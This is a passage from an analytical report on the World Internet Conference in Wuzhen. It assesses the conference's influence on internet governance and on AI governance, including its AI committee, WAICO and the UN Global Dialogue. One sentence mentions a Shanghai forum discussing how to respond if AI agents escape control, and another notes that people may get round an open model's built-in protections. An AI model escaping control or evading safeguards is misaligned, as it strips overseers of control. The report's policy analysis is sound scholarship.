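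Cooperation of this kind can change what police forces do more easily than speeches in Wuzhen can. McKune and Ahmed judged the conference's reach "far less pervasive" than the SCO's. They wrote in 2018 that the "Wuzhen Process", the official name for the reforms Xi proposed at the conference, had yet to take off internationally. They also report that the SCO encouraged its members to attend the conference to meet companies that might invest in their technology sectors. So for Central Asian governments, some of the influence ran from the SCO, the older organisation, to the conference.

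The CAC also has a channel in Africa that is separate from the conference. Yang describes a China-Africa internet forum, held by video in 2021, at which the CAC launched an initiative to build a "community with a shared future in cyberspace" with African countries. Under the initiative, respect for cyber sovereignty was the premise for expanding internet access, and the UN was to lead on governance. An African official who uses this language today could have learned it at that forum. Because the CAC is behind both events and uses the same slogan at both, it is very hard to isolate the effect of either.

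Chinese-built networks may also increase support for China's positions. Hulvey found that governments with more Digital Silk Road projects were more likely to side with China on the 2012 treaty, but found little sign that dependence on trade with China made a difference. The projects could have led governments to support China, or Chinese companies may win more contracts where the government is already friendly.

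Governments that worry about protests organised online also have reason to adopt blocking and surveillance regardless of the conference. Russia, for example, created its national internet blacklist in 2012 and tightened its rules on bloggers in August 2014, three months before the first summit. China's whole system is harder to copy, according to an argument by the scholar Jennifer Pan that Hulvey cites, because most countries let private companies build and run their networks from the start. Yang names no government that changed its laws or practice because of the conference, so the strongest of the four tests remains unmet.

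### Recent endorsements and UN decisions

The conference still attracts praise from the Global South. People's Daily (2026), in *开源开放 共建共享*, quotes the head of Nicaragua's telecoms regulator, who said in November 2026 that the WIC had become an important platform for dialogue, cooperation and consensus on humanity's digital future. But Nicaragua had sponsored resolution 73/27 and voted against the US draft eight years earlier, so this praise does not show a recent change in its position.

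At the same summit, the CAC and the Chinese Academy of Sciences ran a forum on cyberspace cooperation with about 120 delegates. World Internet Conference's *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会全球治理倡议网络空间合作论坛举行* (2026) lists a minister from Cabo Verde and a senior communications official from Tajikistan among the speakers. The forum ended with a chair's statement, which the governments present did not have to sign. Tajikistan is an SCO member and another sponsor of resolution 73/27. Cabo Verde's attendance is more notable, although it too had voted for the resolution in 2018, along with the US draft.

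Two commentaries suggest what else might attract these countries. Pineda Olcay (2026), in *Gobernanza del ciberespacio y la IA*, repeats the case for sovereignty in Spanish, comparing cyberspace to land, sea and air. *Sommet de Wuzhen 2026* (2026), a French-language piece about Pakistan, focuses more on what role developing countries can have in governing AI and whether open-source models could make them more independent. Both appeared on a site run by the Chinese state, so they are limited evidence of opinion abroad. But the questions in the Pakistan piece are reasonable, and they have little to do with who runs the domain name system.

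On that older dispute, recent UN decisions have favoured the multistakeholder model, which the conference was set up to challenge. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024, describes internet governance as global and multistakeholder. In December 2025 the General Assembly completed WSIS+20, its twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, the UN process that created the IGF. The outcome made the IGF, the open meeting that critics have long contrasted with Wuzhen, a permanent UN forum, so its future is more secure. These decisions matter more than any phrase from Wuzhen that diplomats might have worked into either text. Developing countries have supported China on particular votes, but they have not used their majority at the UN to replace the multistakeholder model.

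## Whether the conference's AI work has reached AI safety processes led by the West

Rules for AI are much less settled than those for domain names, so a new body has more room to influence them. On 20 November 2024 the WIC set up a Specialized Committee on Artificial Intelligence, its first permanent branch. The committee had more than 170 members at its launch (China Daily, 2024) and over 190 a year later. Its chief chair is Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba Cloud and runs Zhijiang Lab. The other chairs include the British computer scientist Wendy Hall, Schahram Dustdar of TU Wien in Austria, and Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and served on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI.

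### What the WIC publishes on AI

The committee has programmes on standards, safety and governance, and industry. According to China Daily (2025), they held more than ten meetings in 2025 and produced three pieces of research. The first, announced in *WIC releases report on AI governance* (2025), was about AI and sustainable development. The other two came out at the Wuzhen summit that November.

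One of these was the *Global Artificial Intelligence Standards Development Report*. CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, wrote it with the International AI Governance Association, whose chair, John Higgins, co-leads the standards programme. China Daily (2025) lists the four problems it identifies: technology moves faster than standards, complex supply chains make standards harder to write, the major economies disagree about governance, and developing countries take too little part. The report recommends that international organisations coordinate, governments recognise one another's standards, companies contribute technology, and researchers do more basic work. These recommendations are very general, and most standards bodies already want these things, so it would be hard to recognise the report's influence in a later standard.

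The other report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, is about safety. Zeng led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge. The writing group consisted of staff from Zeng's institute, other Chinese research bodies and the WIC itself, while Hall and several other foreign academics are on a longer list of programme members and contributors. The report proposes a global system centred on the UN. A section on preventing "major global risks" takes up about three of some 35 pages, and much of the rest concerns equal access to AI, fair representation and who should be responsible for what. The opening chapter also criticises export controls as shrinking the space for international cooperation.

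*Research on the Evolutionary Dynamics of the Global AI Divide* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, April 2026) is much more clearly about development. Researchers at Zhejiang University and a research institute in Wuzhen wrote it under the WIC's think tank programme, not the AI committee. They report that Africa has less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity. They argue that rich countries write AI rules around the safety of the most advanced models, while most developing countries have more urgent needs in farming, health care and education.

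Their main remedy is open-source AI, models that developers publish for others to run and adapt. They want regional centres with shared computing time, and a UN-backed library of data and models for languages that current systems handle badly. They also call for minimum safety standards for open models and compulsory human rights assessments for uses such as predictive policing. The last proposal is notable because the chair of the body that published the report runs China's internet regulator, but the report is mainly about access.

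The WIC has also begun work closer to the concerns of Western AI safety researchers. In March 2026 it held a symposium on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. World Internet Conference (2026) lists experts from the OECD and UNESCO among those who discussed a draft outline. The WIC planned to publish a report at the November summit and then one every year. Neither Science and Technology Daily's account of the summit's results nor The Paper's *从两个视角，盘点2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会* (2026) mentions this report, but neither covers every document, so this is only weak evidence of a delay.

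Both accounts gave more attention to an *Action Initiative for Jointly Building Global Open Artificial Intelligence*, which has 18 proposals. 金融界's *乌镇峰会发布开放AI行动倡议 推动算力数据共建共享* (2026) says the initiative calls on countries to share computing power and high-quality data, set up a seed fund for open-source projects, and help developing countries build their own applications on open models. One of the initiative's four headings is security and trustworthiness, but the proposals that Chinese media reported are about access.

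### Links to the summits, the safety report and the institutes

Three processes make up most of the international work on AI safety that Western governments started. The first is a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and moved to Seoul, Paris and, in February 2026, New Delhi. The second is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science, which was commissioned at the first summit. The third is a network of government institutes that test advanced models.

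The most direct test of WIC influence would be to search the summit declarations, the safety report and the network's publications for its name. The WIC's two reviews of the committee's work in 2025, both carried by China Daily, list seminars, reports and new vice-chairs but mention no role in any of the three processes. A list of the New Delhi summit's main results by South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank for developing countries, includes nothing from the WIC. An organisation that wants recognition would probably have advertised a formal role, but a footnote or an informal contact could go unreported, so this is only indirect and weak evidence against WIC influence.

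Information about Western-led AI safety work has reached the WIC. Zeng and colleagues cite the network of institutes and its joint testing of frontier models.

China takes part in the Western-led processes mainly through its government and individual scientists. A vice-minister of science and technology attended the Bletchley summit, and China signed the declaration. Governments nominated experts to an advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report, and China nominated Zeng. Zhang Yaqin, another chair of the WIC committee, was a senior adviser to the report's first full edition, in January 2025.

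These two people are the closest connection between the WIC and the Western-led work. But Zeng was already on the panel for the interim edition of May 2024, six months before the WIC had an AI committee, so he cannot have got his place through that committee. It seems more likely that the WIC recruited him partly because he was already well known abroad.

China was not a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. A group of Chinese institutions presented a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. Its members include Zeng's institute and CAICT, which also lead the WIC's safety and standards programmes. Foreign institutes can therefore discuss model testing with them without going through the WIC.

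The WIC's most tangible contacts with Western institutions are in technical standards. China Daily (2025) identifies Chris Brown of the British Standards Institution, the UK's national standards body, as a special adviser to the standards programme. World Internet Conference (2026) reports that the institution also took part in a WIC symposium in Beijing in May 2026, as did the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank in Geneva, and the expert who represents European standards bodies in China.

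That expert's office, SESEC, summarized the standards report for its European readers and linked to the Chinese text. This is a small sign that the report was noticed in Europe, but the summary follows the WIC's announcement almost point by point and does not mention anybody using the report. Under the four tests, these contacts show attendance but not reuse.

### Distrust and a different agenda

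If the WIC has no formal role in these processes, distrust is one plausible reason. The head of the CAC, China's internet censor, spoke at the committee's launch, and Western governments have little reason to give the agency a say in AI safety. But British and Austrian academics were willing to chair the committee, and Western governments accepted China's participation at Bletchley. General distrust of China therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though distrust of the WIC itself may be a factor.

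Another possible reason is that the WIC mostly works on development, though it also discusses safety, sometimes in useful detail. At the November 2026 summit, two speakers from Chinese AI companies discussed the risks of open models in terms a Western safety institute would find familiar. Gao Xi, an engineer at DeepSeek, said that closed models can be dangerous too but that openness may increase the risks, so colleagues were limiting some abilities of the company's open models. Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on Alibaba's Qwen models, agreed. He said that a developer cannot recall an open model after releasing it, that the model lacks the outside safeguards a company can put around a closed system, and that other people may get round its built-in protections. *从“系好安全带”到“以人为本”，2026年乌镇峰会聚焦AI安全* (赵, 2026) reports both speakers' remarks.

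In Guangming Online's *曾毅：“安全这件事，鱼与熊掌可以兼得”* (2026), Zeng made the more debatable claim that research had shown developers can make a model highly safe without any real loss in its ability to solve problems. If this holds in general, developing countries would have much less reason to see safety rules as a burden. But Zeng does not say in the interview which models or dangers the research covered, and some safety measures may still make a model less useful. For example, a model that refuses to help with a dangerous biology question may also refuse a legitimate researcher.

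The Western-led process has also moved closer to the WIC's agenda. South Centre counted 92 signatories to the New Delhi declaration by March 2026, and says the text stresses open-source AI, wider access and respect for national sovereignty. Much of this would fit in a WIC document. But India hosted the summit and had its own reasons to put developing countries first, so the similarity is not evidence that the WIC influenced the declaration.

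### Beijing's choice of Shanghai

The best-supported explanation is that Beijing prefers other channels for its most important AI diplomacy. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 at the World AI Conference, a separate annual event in Shanghai. The WIC's AI committee was eight months old by then. The government could have built the new organisation on the WIC, though a body of companies and individuals would have been an awkward starting point for a treaty.

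Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before that year's World AI Conference opened. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body headquartered there. A council makes the decisions and a secretariat carries them out. WAICO's priorities are to build AI skills and capacity in developing countries, match countries' needs with suppliers, and support the UN's work.

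Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The 37 members on SESEC's list include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa, but no member of the EU or the G7. By November there were 38, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China had become the first to approve the agreement. The others had made a political commitment by signing but still had to approve the agreement domestically.

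Support for earlier texts from Wuzhen is a poor guide to which governments joined WAICO. Of the seven governments that DigiChina listed as endorsing the 2017 digital economy initiative, only Laos and Serbia are on SESEC's list of those that joined. The two texts had different purposes and came nine years apart, but the small overlap does not support the idea that the WIC built the coalition behind WAICO.

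The Shanghai conference also had more political weight in 2026. Xi gave the keynote there in person, while Li spoke in Wuzhen. According to an AI-generated summary from Caixin Global (2026), Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. The president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand also spoke. Chinese ministries used the event to publish an action plan on AI cooperation (Global Times, *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development*, 2026).

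Shanghai was at least as active on severe risks as the WIC. A chair's statement published by the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) called for AI to remain under human control and warned that frontier systems could threaten critical infrastructure. *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (王 and 高, 2026) describes a safety forum in Shanghai that discussed how to respond if AI agents escape control. Five sets of results came out at the forum, including technical tools and emergency plans, but the report gives few details, so their quality is hard to judge.

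WAICO need not replace the WIC. *携手构建全球人工智能开源生态* (2026), in the party journal *Qiushi*, presents both as examples of China's growing role in international cooperation. It reports that the WIC has more than 240 members from nearly 50 countries and regions, up from the 190 the WIC had claimed earlier. Only states can join WAICO, so Wendy Hall or Alibaba could not become a member. The WIC can still bring such people and companies together, publish research and work on standards. But governments that want training, computing power or a vote now have a better reason to turn to WAICO in Shanghai, which probably leaves the WIC in a supporting role on AI.

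### The case for these bodies, and against them

The Chinese argument for open models and new institutions starts with cost. *Qiushi* argues that small companies in developing countries cannot afford to train a large model or keep paying for the leading closed ones. It accuses some countries of trying to monopolise advanced chips, data and computing power, and says AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people.

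The benefits can be real. Xinhua describes Sunflower, a system that gives Ugandan farmers advice in local languages. Its developer, Ernest Mwebaze, built it on Qwen because Qwen was cheaper, easier to adapt and better at those languages. This strongly supports Alibaba's decision to publish the model, but it does little to show whether Uganda needed a conference or a treaty.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the WAICO signing, praised China's open models but called for internationally recognised governance standards on model testing and liability, according to Caixin Global. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) quotes an Asian diplomat as saying that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" that the AI race is leaving behind. The diplomat also said China had made inroads in Southeast Asia by helping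 countries build AI capacity.

SESEC is more sceptical. Most WAICO members have limited technical capabilities, so it questions whether they will shape the rules or simply adopt standards led by China, a pattern it compares to the Belt and Road Initiative. The worry is reasonable, but WAICO is too new for anyone to know which will happen.

The South Centre argues that the many high-level AI meetings of recent years have created a fragmented system that pushes aside the priorities of many developing countries. It wants the UN to connect these meetings. This criticism applies to the Western-led summits, but it is also a reason to be wary of adding new Chinese-led bodies.

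### The UN's Global Dialogue

The UN's own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. Fudan University (2026) describes it as a place where all 193 member states can speak on an equal footing alongside companies, academics and social organisations. A separate scientific panel of 40 people reviews the evidence. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, leads the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, so the UN's work already has a direct link to the Western-led process.

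The Dialogue fits the WIC's call for a UN-centred system, but the WIC's report cannot have led to it. The General Assembly adopted the terms for both the Dialogue and the panel in August 2025, more than two months before the report came out, and the report cites the resolution.

In Geneva, too, the Chinese government made its own case without needing the WIC. TNW, citing Reuters, reports that US officials argued that heavy regulation would hold back breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap, open models as a public good. The WIC planned a smaller contribution, a session on standards at the ITU's AI for Good summit, which took place back to back with the Dialogue.

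One idea from Wuzhen, which Zeng suggested in his November 2026 interview, is that countries should notify one another of serious AI safety incidents so that the same failure is not repeated elsewhere. If delegates in New York adopt such a scheme and their records refer to the WIC's work, the conference would have a much stronger claim to influence than it has now. Without those records, the scheme would not be sufficient evidence, because the idea is common.
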